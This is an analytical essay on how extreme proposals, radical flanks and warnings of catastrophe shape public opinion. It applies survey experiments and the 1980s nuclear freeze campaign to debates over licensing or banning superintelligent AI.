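The share of recipients who gave $100 almost tripled when that amount moved from the top of the list to the middle. Although the sample was large, this result is based on only 61 gifts, eight of them in the comparison group.

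The "tripling" is probably too high as well. Ekström sent appeals in the spring and the autumn, and recipients gave $100 far more often in the autumn. Only 12 per cent of the comparison group's appeals went out in the autumn, against 22 per cent for each of the other two groups, so those groups would have had more $100 gifts even if the suggested amounts made no difference. His main calculation pools the two seasons without correcting for this. He found the same pattern within each season, so the imbalance is unlikely to explain the whole increase.

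The third row of the table is surprising because people who saw only $10 and $500 gave $100 about as often as people who saw it printed in the middle of a list. In the published version of the study, Ekström (2020) concludes that the higher maximum caused the effect, and that people then found their own compromise. He thinks donors were unsure what a normal gift was and used the suggested amounts to estimate it.

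If that is right, a campaign for a ban on superintelligence could make stricter rules seem more normal even if nobody presents licensing as the middle option. But voters have less reason than donors to judge what is normal from the range of options they see. The hospital took its $10 and $500 amounts from the 10th and 90th percentiles of past gifts, so the range reflected what others had given, whereas anyone can demand a ban regardless of what most people want.

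### Extreme policies and their milder neighbours

The political scientist Gabor Simonovits tested the idea on ordinary political issues in six survey experiments, which had about 4,000 participants according to Reason's *How Political Extremism Sways Presidential Elections and Public Policy*. Everyone considered a moderate liberal policy and a moderate conservative one, and some people also saw an extreme version of one or the other. On the American minimum wage, the moderate policies were to keep it at $7.25 an hour or raise it to $10.10, and the extreme ones were to cut it to $5.10 or raise it to $15.10. On immigration, the moderate policies made it somewhat easier or harder to enter the country, and the extreme ones removed all limits or banned immigration. The other issues were welfare and abortion.

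On each issue, the extreme policy made the moderate one on the same side look more centrist. It also made people more likely to prefer that moderate policy to its rival. People placed the policies differently, but Simonovits found no sign that their own positions had moved.

An AI example with invented numbers shows how that can change a preference. On the earlier scale from 0 (no rules) to 10 (a worldwide ban), a voter at 5 might place a voluntary code at 3 and licensing at 8, and prefer the code because it is closer. After hearing a proposal for a ban, the same voter places licensing at 6 and now prefers it, despite still being at 5 and having learned nothing new about AI. Someone who already wanted a ban would prefer licensing to the code either way, and Simonovits didn't expect extreme proposals to affect people with extreme views.

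Reason describes the effects as relatively small, but sees them as a sign that campaigners who keep pressing an issue can eventually get it into mainstream debate. That doesn't follow from one-off surveys. The effects might add up with repetition, or people might get used to the extreme proposal and stop adjusting their views. Opponents would also have time to answer.

Candidates seem to benefit from the same contrast. In three survey experiments in Israel, voters rated a candidate as more centrist when a more extreme one appeared alongside. But looking centrist may not win many votes. Reason also reports an analysis of American presidential elections from 1948 to 2012 by the political scientist Marty Cohen and colleagues, who found that a candidate's ideology made very little difference after accounting for conditions such as the economy. The largest effect they found was in 1980, when worries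 about Ronald Reagan's conservatism may have given his opponent an extra 1.3 per cent of the vote in an election Reagan won easily.

### Radical groups and moderate groups

Researchers have studied a similar question about campaigners. A radical flank is a group within a movement whose aims or methods are more extreme than the others', and the radical flank effect is the change it causes in support for the moderates. The sociologist Herbert Haines, who coined the term, studied donations to seven major American civil rights organisations between 1952 and 1970 and concluded that radical action had helped the moderates (Waging Nonviolence, 2022). Such records can't establish cause, because radicals may turn to harsher methods when, and because, the moderates are already winning the public over, and the moderates' gains would then be wrongly credited to the radicals.

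Simpson, Willer and Feinberg (2022), in *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions*, randomly assigned people to read about different groups. Their first experiment, with 1,116 Americans, was about animal rights, and their second, with 1,656, was about climate change. Participants first read about one group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied separately, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same.

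In the climate experiment, the first group wanted either to phase out fossil fuels in cars and buildings over 15 years or, in the radical version, to end all fossil fuel use within one year. Its activists either held peaceful marches and teach-ins or damaged fossil fuel companies' property and threw stones and bottles at employees' cars. The moderate group lobbied governments, organised petitions and peaceful demonstrations, and taught people about the science.

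Radical tactics increased support for the moderates. Average support for the moderate climate group was 73.2 on a 100-point scale among people who had read about the stone-throwing, and 69.3 among those who had read about the marches. In the animal rights experiment, the figures were 5.25 and 5.01 on a seven-point scale. Both gaps are small, about a seventh of a standard deviation. Participants also saw the moderates' tactics as less radical after reading about violent tactics, and the effect didn't depend on whether they were Republicans, Democrats or independents.

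Radical aims had no significant effect on support for the moderate group in either experiment, although people in the animal rights experiment identified with it slightly more when the other group was radical. Radical aims greatly reduced support for the radicals themselves. Support for the first animal rights group averaged 4.46 when it wanted better conditions on farms and 2.53 when it wanted to end all human use of animals for food.

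The most relevant result for AI concerns peaceful groups with radical aims, the closest match in the experiments to the people who want to ban superintelligence, whose aims are radical and whose methods are mostly peaceful. Support for the moderates was slightly higher when the other group was peaceful with radical aims than when it was peaceful with moderate aims, at 70.2 against 68.4 in the climate experiment and 5.12 against 4.90 in the animal rights experiment. Both differences are in the direction the campaigners would hope for, but are small enough to be chance.

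Simonovits's results seem to conflict with this, since the extreme policies he tested did raise support for the moderate ones. One possible reason is that his policies were easy to place on a scale. A minimum wage of $10.10 lies between $7.25 and $15.10. The moderate climate group had no comparable demand, so people could not easily compare it with a demand to end fossil fuels within a year. If so, a call to ban superintelligence should raise support for a specific licensing bill more than for an organisation that asks people to take AI safety seriously.

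### Just Stop Oil and the contrary findings

In November 2022 the British climate group Just Stop Oil spent a week blocking the M25, the motorway around London. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed 1,415 people before and after the protests for *Radical Climate Protests Linked to Increases in Public Support for Moderate Organizations* (2024). People who had become more aware of Just Stop Oil also came to support and identify more with Friends of the Earth, a much milder organisation.

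This study has the advantage of examining a real protest, which participants heard about amid ordinary news coverage, much of it hostile. But it did not randomly assign people to hear about the motorway protest. Those who noticed it may have been paying more attention to climate news in general, and the UN's annual climate conference was under way in Egypt that week. Brent Simpson worked on both this study and the 2022 experiments, so they are not fully independent.

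*Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Support for the Climate Movement* reports a larger experiment that found no such effect. In a survey, 8,001 French citizens read about a peaceful march, the occupation of an office building, a blockade of public transport or damage to infrastructure. The extreme actions did not increase support for a more moderate climate group, and they lowered support for the activists, willingness to join the climate movement, and support for policies such as a carbon tax on fossil fuel companies. More extreme actions caused larger drops.

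That experiment should carry a lot of weight because it used a representative sample and had almost three times as many participants as Simpson and colleagues' two experiments combined. The results could differ because of differences between France and the United States, or because of how participants perceived the moderate groups. A gap of a seventh of a standard deviation may also not replicate reliably.

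Other researchers have not found that radical tactics reduce support for the cause itself. Nylund and colleagues ran two studies, one with 178 Australian psychology students and one with 511 people in Britain, comparing a rally of people holding placards with activists who blockaded and spray-painted property. According to Anthropocene Magazine's *the backlash paradox of radical climate protests* (2025), Nylund thinks radical tactics can alienate people from the activists, but found no evidence that they reduce support for climate action. In The Week's *Just Stop Oil*, a researcher reports that whatever lowered support for protesters had no effect on support for their demands. This held in Britain, the United States and Poland, for protests about racial justice and abortion rights as well as the climate.

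*Assessing claims of counterproductivity of Just Stop Oil's civil disobedience* combines surveys with an analysis of media coverage. It finds that the group got a great deal of publicity and did not turn the public against Britain's net zero policies, but that its effect on support for the climate movement was ambiguous. On balance, radical protest reliably makes people dislike the protesters, but any benefit to moderates or harm to the cause is small and uncertain.

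### Two predictions for AI

These experiments support opposite predictions about calls to ban superintelligence. Licensing could gain support because it looks moderate beside a ban, an effect psychologists call contrast. Something like this may have happened with the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Alternatively, people who find a ban absurd could conclude that everyone worried about AI is absurd, including those who only want companies to report accidents. This effect is called assimilation, or guilt by association.

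Simpson and colleagues note that their participants read about the moderate and radical groups within minutes of each other, which makes contrast more likely. With a longer gap, people might remember only that animal rights activists or climate activists are extreme. Opponents can also encourage that impression by treating the two groups as one, and the researchers think this could cancel or even reverse the benefit to moderates. Moderates who openly distance themselves from the radicals should gain more.

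In the 2026 AI debate, Trump's "hoax" posts grouped chief executives with campaigners, while Amodei distinguished his call for a slowdown from calls for a pause. Under the radical flank account, this distinction should have made his proposals more popular, and the campaigners he distanced himself from should have helped him.

The experiments on contrast mostly add one extreme, which favours the moderate option beside it. But a minister who mentions both a ban and no regulation would probably make every policy in between look more reasonable, including a voluntary code and a licensing law. That would help a government defend whichever policy it has already chosen.

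No published experiment appears to have tested either prediction on AI, though researchers could do so fairly cheaply. They could ask one group to choose between a voluntary code and licensing, and give a second group the same choice after telling them about a proposed ban. A third group would read about the ban along with a critic who calls all concern about AI catastrophe "doomerism". The researchers would need to measure belief in the risk as well as policy preferences, because someone could come to see licensing as moderate and still think it nonsense that AI might escape human control. A related group of studies tests how warnings of catastrophe affect readers, but those studies concern the content of a message rather than the options presented alongside it.

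Even a good experiment of this kind would leave out much of what happens in politics. Participants would spend a few minutes on a choice that changes nothing, and no party would be attached to any of the options. Voters often learn which party supports a bill before they learn what is in it, and a licensing law that their own party's leader has called a hoax may not look moderate to them, whatever the alternatives are. Simpson and colleagues' finding that Republicans and Democrats reacted alike is only mildly reassuring here, because no politician appeared in the materials to influence either side.

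## Experiments on how people react to warnings of catastrophe

A warning that AI could kill everyone may convince people that the danger is real, make AI a higher political priority for them, or lead them to act, for example by signing a petition or writing to their representative. It can have one of these effects without the others. Most experiments on AI messages have measured only belief, although politicians and campaigners usually care more about priorities and action.

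### The claim that catastrophe distracts from present harms

A 2023 *Nature* editorial, quoted in *Big bang, low bar*, urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". The worry is that attention is limited, so each story about extinction leaves less of it for biased software, deepfake pornography or lost jobs. A minister can use this argument to present a shift from superintelligence to online abuse as a service to victims rather than an evasion.

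Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading about existential risks draws attention away from immediate harms. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. The February study had 3,000 American participants, the May study 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the June study 4,800 Americans. Participants were split into groups that read five news headlines with short opening texts, all about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. A control group read no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times.

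The existential headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in February and 0.25 in June. They did not consistently reduce concern about present harms, and in February they raised ratings of AI's capability to cause such harms by 0.18 points. The June rise of 0.12 points was no longer significant after the researchers corrected for testing multiple hypotheses.

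One result supports the distraction argument. In May, people who had read about existential risk expected present harms to have less impact, by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, a difference that narrowly missed significance after the correction. The June study repeated the question and found a rise of 0.11, small enough to be chance. That estimate and its P value imply a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly -0.2 to +0.4, which is hard to reconcile with a fall of 0.42. Half the May participants were British, and each person rated one statement of each kind instead of all of them, so some groups may still react as the *Nature* editors feared, but the experiments give no good reason to expect this of readers in general.

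People rated present harms as more likely than existential ones, and thought AI more capable of causing them, whatever they had read. In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi describes respondents as "much more worried about present risks". The ratings don't quite show that, because AI systems already discriminate and spread misinformation. Anyone who follows the news should rate those harms as more likely than extinction, even if extinction worries them a great deal. People also gave the two kinds of risk about the same score for impact. It's hard to believe that they consider biased software as bad as the end of humanity, so perhaps a ten-point scale can't capture the difference, or they didn't take the catastrophe literally.

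The experiments are good evidence against the claim that reading about catastrophe makes ordinary people care less about present harms, but they didn't test effects on institutions. A parliamentary committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on deepfakes, even if every member is as worried about deepfakes as before. A newspaper editor likewise has limited space on the front page. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the finding leaves open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

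A critic needs a longer causal argument to show that talk of existential risk distracts institutions. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) reconstructs one, in which such talk increases hype and investment, gives technology executives a bigger part in the debate, and lets companies steer discussion towards the future. The paper questions whether the talk has any of these effects, and whether they would draw attention from present harms. In recent communications, for example, companies express strong concern about immediate harms that could damage their brands. The paper concedes, however, that executives who resist regulation while advocating self-regulation could distract from current problems.

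Arvind Narayanan, the sceptic who co-wrote "AI as Normal Technology", said in response to the experiments that he had been wrong about the distraction argument, though he had changed his mind more than a year earlier. He doesn't think the argument has been right about advocacy coalitions either, because since 2023 campaigners on present harms and on catastrophe have often benefited from each other's work. Researchers could check this by counting parliamentary questions and news stories about bias before and after a period of heavy publicity about extinction, such as the one in September 2026.

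Talk of present harms could also draw attention away from catastrophe. A finding that warnings of catastrophe don't distract from present harms is no evidence about this reverse effect. Someone worried about it could cite Narayan's speech at Imperial College, which moved quickly from superintelligence to online harms.

### How far a warning changes belief

Five headlines take a minute or two to read. Researchers have also tested longer warnings, but mostly by questioning the same people before and after the warning, with no comparison group.

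On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, such as that systems trained on human writing may be better able to understand human values. The audience also asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed a survey both before and after the event. Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power, assuming that companies carried on largely unimpeded, rose from 50 to 70 per cent.

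That jump looks large partly because people chose among seven ranges, and the median moved from one range (40 to 60 per cent) to the next. The mean rose by only about six points, from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent. Of the 89 people, 54 gave the same answer both times, 29 went up and 6 went down.

Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject before the talk raised their estimates, and none lowered them. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them. Two people are too few to show that experts find the case less convincing the more they hear of it, but the increases among newcomers are what one would expect if the talk gave them new arguments.

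The audience was very different from the general public. They had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their median estimate before Soares spoke was ten times the 5 per cent that AI researchers gave in 2023. The researchers' question was similar but did not assume that companies would go unimpeded. About half of the roughly 180 people present are missing from the matched results. Those who answered twice gave their second answer just after hearing a speaker whose opinion was obvious, so some may have felt pressure to agree, even anonymously. Soares was also an author of the study, though most of these limits are stated in the paper.

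Existential Risk Observatory, which campaigns to raise awareness of such dangers, had earlier found a similar change in a broader audience. It showed articles or videos to 500 American and Dutch adults, and their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. This study had no control group either, and people who answer the same question before and after a warning can easily guess what the researcher hopes to see.

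*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) tested whether describing AI in human terms, such as saying that a model "thinks", affects readers' views. Participants read seven or eight pages about AI with or without such language, and the wording made little or no difference. To check that reading could change views at all, the researchers gave another group a "Doomsday" packet with excerpts from three articles on catastrophic risks and major social harms. The analysis of that packet covers 97 Americans.

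After reading the warning, people had a more negative view of AI's effect on society and less confidence that testing could make AI safe. The data were about 147,000 times more likely if views of AI's effect on society had changed than if they hadn't, and about 37 times more likely if confidence in testing had changed. These ratios, called Bayes factors, measure the strength of the evidence for a change, not the size of the change.

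The result on social impact is more trustworthy than the one on safety testing because people answered an identical question both times. For safety testing, the second survey used different questions from the first, and everyone got them in the same order. If people tended to answer the later questions more pessimistically, confidence would seem to fall regardless of what they had read. The evidence was inconclusive on the subject closest to the catastrophic claim, which was whether humans could lose control of AI.

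If the fall in confidence is real, it is awkward for centrist politicians. Governments that accept the warning tend to propose testing, as with Sunak's institute and Trump's accord. A frightening account of the danger could persuade voters both that there is a problem and that testing won't solve it.

### Extinction compared with jobs and children

Campaigners who want stricter rules disagree about whether to mention extinction. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue for leading with harms that people can picture in their own lives. Two of the four work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies public attitudes to AI to mobilise people. The other two work at Blue State, a campaign agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. All four accept that extinction is a serious danger, so they had no motive to play it down. But Seismic had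 surveyed five countries a few months earlier and already favoured jobs and relationships as themes.

On 20 and 21 October 2025, 1,063 Americans compared 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each of 15 questions showed four random messages, and people picked the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs scored highest, and those about children also did well. Existential risk came last overall and last or second-last in most demographic groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

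This method measures which messages people prefer, not whether a message changed what anyone believed or did. The ranking could be the same whether all 18 messages made people want to take political action or none did. Trippenbach and colleagues set out to learn what would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but nobody in the study had the chance to do either. Their focus groups give reason to doubt that people would act on the messages they prefer. Participants cared a great deal about jobs but rarely saw them as a reason for political action, since they thought retraining was their own responsibility.

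Three messages are also too few to judge a theme reliably. A single line about an AI therapist lowered the average for mental health, which would otherwise have scored about zero, meaning that people picked its messages as best and worst equally often. Better-written messages might have raised the score for existential risk too. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did modestly well, mainly among Trump voters and the oldest respondents. An AI-assisted weapon that kills millions is a catastrophe by any ordinary definition, so the ranking is stronger evidence against warning of extinction than against warning of mass death.

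Trippenbach and colleagues suggest three psychological reasons for the poor result: people avoid thinking about their own death, they underestimate exponential growth, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own experience. The team acknowledges that nobody has tested these mechanisms on AI messages. The first explanation has weak support. It relies on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their existing view of the world. About twenty laboratories jointly repeated one of the theory's best-known experiments and found no effect.

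Although they take the larger danger seriously, they recommend a form of narrowing. They hope that anger about chatbots and children will lead to laws on independent audits, liability and testing before release, which would also help against catastrophe. They admit that a campaign could get no further than shallow measures, such as age limits on chatbots.

### Warnings before and after the Hugging Face break-in

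Most of these tests took place before the break-in at Hugging Face. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research company Engagious, compares messages tested before and after the full story came out. In a dial test, people turn a dial up or down as they listen to a script, so researchers can see which sentences win them over. Engagious held sessions with conservative and liberal men and women in late July and again in mid-August.

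In July the script said that people should worry about catastrophe because Musk, Altman and Amodei had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. In August the script replaced the executives' warnings with a plain account of the break-in. Most participants hadn't heard of the break-in, many were horrified, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect" on both liberals and conservatives.

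That fits how people usually judge an unfamiliar danger, by whether they can think of an example. But the August script also added an admission that the danger sounded like Hollywood science fiction, and replaced a weak argument that AI makes people stupid with a stronger one that it is dehumanising. Engagious publishes no sample size or scores, and there was no control group, so outsiders cannot tell how large the effect was or how much of it came from the break-in.

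In July, people supported six specific measures whether or not they worried about catastrophe, including federal testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, and a "kill switch" for use in a crisis. Conservatives favoured these measures more than "more regulation" in general. A politician could therefore win support for moderate rules without persuading anyone that AI might escape control. But if those rules prove too weak, voters who backed testing to protect their children will have been given no reason to back an international limit on superintelligence. Some conservative men, however, worried that domestic rules would leave China free to carry on, and most of those men favoured a binding international agreement.

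### Balanced messages and competing messages

*Siri, Show Me Scary Images of AI* (Bingaman, Brewer and colleagues, 2021) comes closest to comparing a balanced message with an alarming one. In March 2020, a nationally representative sample of 1,936 American adults read a definition of AI. Some also read a hopeful sentence, an alarming one, or both. The hopeful sentence said that AI could make people safer, improve lives and solve many problems. The alarming one said that AI brought many dangers, would disrupt lives and "could spell the end of humanity". Participants then said whether they supported developing, funding and banning AI, and the researchers combined the answers into a score from 0 to 4, with higher scores more favourable to AI.

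| What people read after the definition | Average support for AI |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.50 |
| Hopeful sentence | 2.59 |
| Alarming sentence | 2.41 |
| Both sentences | 2.55 |

Only the difference between people who read the hopeful sentence and people who read the alarming one was statistically significant, and it was small, about a sixth of a standard deviation. People who read both ended up close to people who read neither. This is consistent with the two sentences cancelling each other out, but the effects were too small for the experiment to prove it.

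The pictures affected support only in combination with the words. Support was lowest (2.22) among people who saw film villains such as the Terminator with the alarming sentence, and highest (2.70) among those who saw Siri and Alexa with the hopeful one.

Article-length messages have had larger effects than single sentences. In May 2024, Americans who read a mock news article of about 400 words on how AI could harm jobs, health care and education supported developing AI less than people who read only a definition, by two-thirds of a point on a seven-point scale. They also supported federal regulation slightly more, by a fifth of a point. This shows that a text about AI can change policy views, but the article covered everyday harms, and a text about catastrophe may not have the same effect.

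A message that mentions a benefit and a danger is balanced in a different sense from a minister's claim to stand between doomers and accelerationists. Nobody seems to have tested such a claim against a plain warning about AI, though that comparison would be the most useful test of centrist framing. Both messages would need to contain the same facts and the same policy, so that only the description of the two camps differed.

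The political scientists Dennis Chong and James Druckman have explained why one message loses much of its force when people hear another. In their account, a person's attitude is a weighted sum of the considerations that bear on it:

attitude = Σ (value of each consideration × weight the person gives it)

A frame mainly changes how much weight people give to each consideration. Suppose a voter scores a licensing law for AI at +6 for making disaster less likely and −4 for its cost to the economy (the numbers are invented). If both count equally, the voter's support is 0.5 × 6 − 0.5 × 4 = +1, which is lukewarm. After an alarming speech, the voter gives safety a weight of 0.8 and cost 0.2, and support rises to +4. When an opponent then talks about jobs, the weights return to 0.5 each and support falls back to +1. Throughout, the voter holds the same view of how valuable safety is and how much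 the law would cost.

A consideration affects a person's attitude only if they understand it, have it in mind and regard it as relevant. A one-sided message can work just by bringing a consideration to mind. A competing message adds an opposing argument, but it also gives people more reason to ask which argument is better, and weak arguments tend to lose influence. In experiments that Chong and Druckman published in 2007, on subjects such as limits to urban growth, opposing frames of similar strength largely cancelled out. A strong frame had more influence than a weak one even when people heard the weak one repeatedly.

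Time has a similar effect. People forget why a consideration seemed so pressing, think of other things, and gradually move back towards the weight they first gave it. In experiments published in 2010, Chong and Druckman presented opposing messages days or weeks apart, and people often leaned towards whichever they had heard last. Those who had formed a firm opinion on hearing the first message were better at holding on to it.

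None of the AI studies above questioned participants again weeks later, so they measured effects when those were probably largest, and usually without an opposing argument. The Engagious sessions did include an opposing script, but it was full of claims about AI's benefits that participants didn't believe, and a minister's speech faces stronger opposition than that. In September 2026, Americans heard Coxon, Amodei and Trump within a single week. On Chong and Druckman's account, whichever of them a voter heard last had an advantage, whether or not that speaker was right.

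The experiments may also understate some effects. Participants who had already heard about extinction, as many people had by 2024, had less to learn from five headlines. Unlike a change of emphasis, a real break-in is new information, and it may change both the value a person puts on safety and the weight they give it. Such a change should last longer than the effect of a clever phrase, although even real disasters fade from the news.

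### Lessons from climate messages

Researchers have studied frightening messages about the climate for much longer. In 2011 the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer published two experiments that suggested dire warnings can backfire. They thought many people believe the world is basically fair, and that a forecast of terrible suffering for innocent people, including children, contradicts this belief. Doubting the forecast is easier for these people than giving up the belief.

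In the first experiment, students read a news article about global warming that ended either with the devastation to come or with possible solutions. Among those who strongly believed in a just world, the dire ending increased scepticism. In the second experiment, researchers primed some people to think of the world as fair, then showed everyone frightening short films. The primed group became more sceptical about global warming and less willing to reduce their own emissions.

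The two experiments are too weak to show that campaigners shouldn't frighten people, though campaigners have often drawn that lesson from them. They had only about 140 participants between them. The first also compared a dire ending without solutions to a hopeful ending with them, so the lack of a solution may have put readers off as much as the fear did. Research on health warnings suggests the same. A 2015 review by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, which covered more than 27,000 people, found that appeals to fear generally do change attitudes and behaviour, and work better when they tell people what they can do.

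Madalina Vlasceanu and a large international team ran a far bigger test, published in 2024, with 59,440 people in 63 countries. It compared 11 ways of encouraging climate action, one of which was to describe the consequences of climate change in gloomy terms. The researchers measured belief in climate change, support for policies to address it, and willingness to share information about it on social media. They also gave people a dull task, screening pages of numbers, and had a tree planted for each page completed.

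The gloomy message raised sharing by about 12 per cent, more than any other approach, but lowered the number of trees people earned. None of the 11 approaches increased tree planting, and several others reduced it, so gloom can't fully explain the drop. Reading or writing about the climate also took time, which may have left people with less patience for the number task that earned the trees. Most effects were small and occurred mainly among people who weren't already sceptical about climate change.

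AI differs from climate change in ways that could affect how people react to warnings. People can reduce their own emissions a little, whereas nothing an ordinary person does at home makes a superintelligence safer, so warnings about AI may leave people feeling more helpless. But reducing the risk from AI doesn't require most voters to give up a car or a gas boiler. The difference between sharing and effort probably does carry over to AI, because sharing an alarming post about AI takes as little effort as sharing one about the climate.

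### Belief, priority and action

There is fairly good evidence that warnings of AI catastrophe change what people believe. Headlines about existential risk made people take the danger more seriously in large randomised experiments, and longer warnings shifted views in the same direction. The AI studies show little sign of the backlash that Feinberg and Willer described. However, the typical change is modest, and nobody knows how much of it lasts a month.

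A warning can convince more people that AI threatens humanity without making AI a higher priority for them. In Jain (2026), *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*, 27 per cent of American voters thought it likely that AI would make humanity extinct, but only 6 per cent named AI as one of their two top issues. In the Harvard audience, 93 per cent agreed before the talk that the risk should be a global priority and 96 per cent agreed after it, but agreeing was easy because the survey didn't ask what should rank lower. Trippenbach and colleagues made people choose between messages about AI, but not between AI and the cost of living. Their result therefore makes jobs and children only a sensible first guess at what would raise AI's importance to voters.

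There is the least evidence on whether warnings lead people to act. Even support for a policy, which is easier than acting, doesn't automatically follow from fear. In the four experiments in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025), describing an AI as autonomous made people see it as more harmful but didn't increase their support for policies to control it. People who saw more harm also tended to be more cautious about AI, with correlations between 0.45 and 0.58, so a survey alone might have suggested that making people see more harm would make them more cautious. Hoes and Gilardi included a petition among their 19 outcomes, but their published article concentrates on what people thought AI could do, how likely that was and how much it would matter. To find out whether a warning gets people to act, a campaign would have to count letters, donations or votes,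 and the climate results suggest that the most shared message won't necessarily produce the most of these.

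## The nuclear arms debate of the 1980s

The American argument over nuclear weapons lasted most of a decade, whereas survey experiments last a few minutes. It involved organised opponents, party loyalties and votes in Congress, and historians know how it ended. A mass movement made one simple demand, President Ronald Reagan attacked it, and experts and senators offered a series of proposals that fell between the two positions.

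### The freeze

Randall Forsberg, who wrote the demand, had once worked as a typist at a peace research institute in Stockholm. There she learned that talks on banning nuclear tests had broken down because the United States wanted seven inspections a year and the Soviet Union would accept only three. "Why not compromise on five?" she wondered, according to the publisher Macmillan.

By 1979 American peace groups were asking their own government to stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. The historian Lawrence Wittner, in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, describes how Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the halt applied to both superpowers. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race," published in April 1980, asked the United States and the Soviet Union to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, as well as missiles and new aircraft designed mainly to deliver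 them. Neither side would have to give up anything it already had, and cuts could come later.

Forsberg explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the freeze proposal "had to be simple, effective and bilateral in order to involve people." Few voters could follow experts' arguments about throw-weights and launcher ceilings, but anyone could understand a call to stop. Waging Nonviolence's *Framing matters* (2012) also credits the campaign's success to the power of the concept. Simplicity had a technical purpose too, as Forsberg argued in *Bilateral nuclear-weapon freeze* that a complete halt would be easier to verify than a partial one, presumably because any new missile an inspector saw would be a violation.

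The freeze organisers worked hard to look ordinary. They turned down offers of office space from peace groups on the East Coast and put their headquarters in St. Louis. In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On 12 June nearly a million people demonstrated in New York, by Wittner's account the largest political rally in American history up to then. Ten states voted on the freeze that year, Wisconsin in September and the others in November, and all but one approved it. About a third of the national electorate had the chance to vote on it.

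Five polls in 1983 found average support of 72 per cent for a freeze, with 20 per cent against. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *Research Reports*, three-quarters of Americans in late 1982 supported a freeze that was verifiable and gave the Soviets no significant advantage. A politician could therefore accept the voters' conditions and still oppose the freeze by saying that it didn't meet them. The Heritage Foundation's *The Hard Facts the Nuclear Freeze Ignores* called it a "false answer" to real problems. Many arms control specialists were also doubtful and insisted that a freeze would take many years to negotiate, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Nuclear Weapons Freeze and Arms Control*.

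Reagan went further, much as Donald Trump did with AI warnings in 2026. In November 1982 he said that "foreign agents" had helped instigate the campaign. The chairman of the House Intelligence Committee replied that the FBI and CIA had no evidence that the Soviets were directing or manipulating it.

### What Congress did with it

Senators Edward Kennedy and Mark Hatfield announced a freeze resolution in March 1982. Senators Henry Jackson and John Warner wrote an alternative that soon had 61 Senate sponsors. Time's *Congress and the White House agonize over arms control* quotes Jackson's objection to the freeze: "If you freeze first, Western Europe is left naked." He meant that the Soviets already had medium-range missiles aimed at Europe, while the American missiles intended to match them had not yet arrived. In August the House changed the freeze resolution along similar lines, so that a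 freeze would come only after both countries had sharply reduced their strategic forces to equal levels, an approach Reagan had endorsed, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

The House passed a freeze resolution in May 1983, but only after opponents had added many amendments. According to the Voteview database's *98th Congress > House > Vote 83* (1983), nothing in the resolution would prevent the United States from modernising and deploying nuclear weapons until it and the Soviet Union ratified an agreement. Even under a freeze, each side could replace old weapons one for one with new ones of the same type. NZPA-Reuter's *Symbolic freeze vote tied to arms cuts* adds that the freeze would lapse if reductions didn't follow within a set time, and that the resolution was not binding. In a statement kept by the Reagan Library (1983), Reagan welcomed the amendments but complained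 that the resolution was "internally inconsistent", though his own supporters had largely caused the inconsistency.

During the same months Congress was also voting on the MX, a new missile with ten warheads.

| Date | Decision | Vote | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 August 1982 | House puts reductions before a freeze | 204–202 | Voteview |
| 7 December 1982 | House deletes $988 million for the MX | 245–176 | Voteview |
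| 4 May 1983 | House passes the amended freeze | 278–149 | Voteview |
| 24 May 1983 | House approves spending on the MX | 239–186 | Voteview |
| 31 October 1983 | Senate sets aside Kennedy's freeze proposal | 58–40 | Voteview |

The 278 votes for the freeze and the 239 for the new missile total 517. The House has only 435 seats, so at least 82 members voted for both within three weeks. The resolution expressly allowed new weapons in the meantime, so they broke no promise. But a campaigner who had spent two years collecting signatures to stop missiles like the MX could hardly have called the result a victory.

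### The Harvard group

In June 1982 Harvard's president, Derek Bok, asked five professors to write an objective guide to nuclear issues. They and a graduate student, Scott Sagan, soon decided that they couldn't leave out their own opinions. Their book, *Living with Nuclear Weapons*, was due out on 1 June 1983. It treats both nuclear disarmament and nuclear superiority as "atomic escapism", and deterrence as a necessary evil that "can be tolerated, but never liked".

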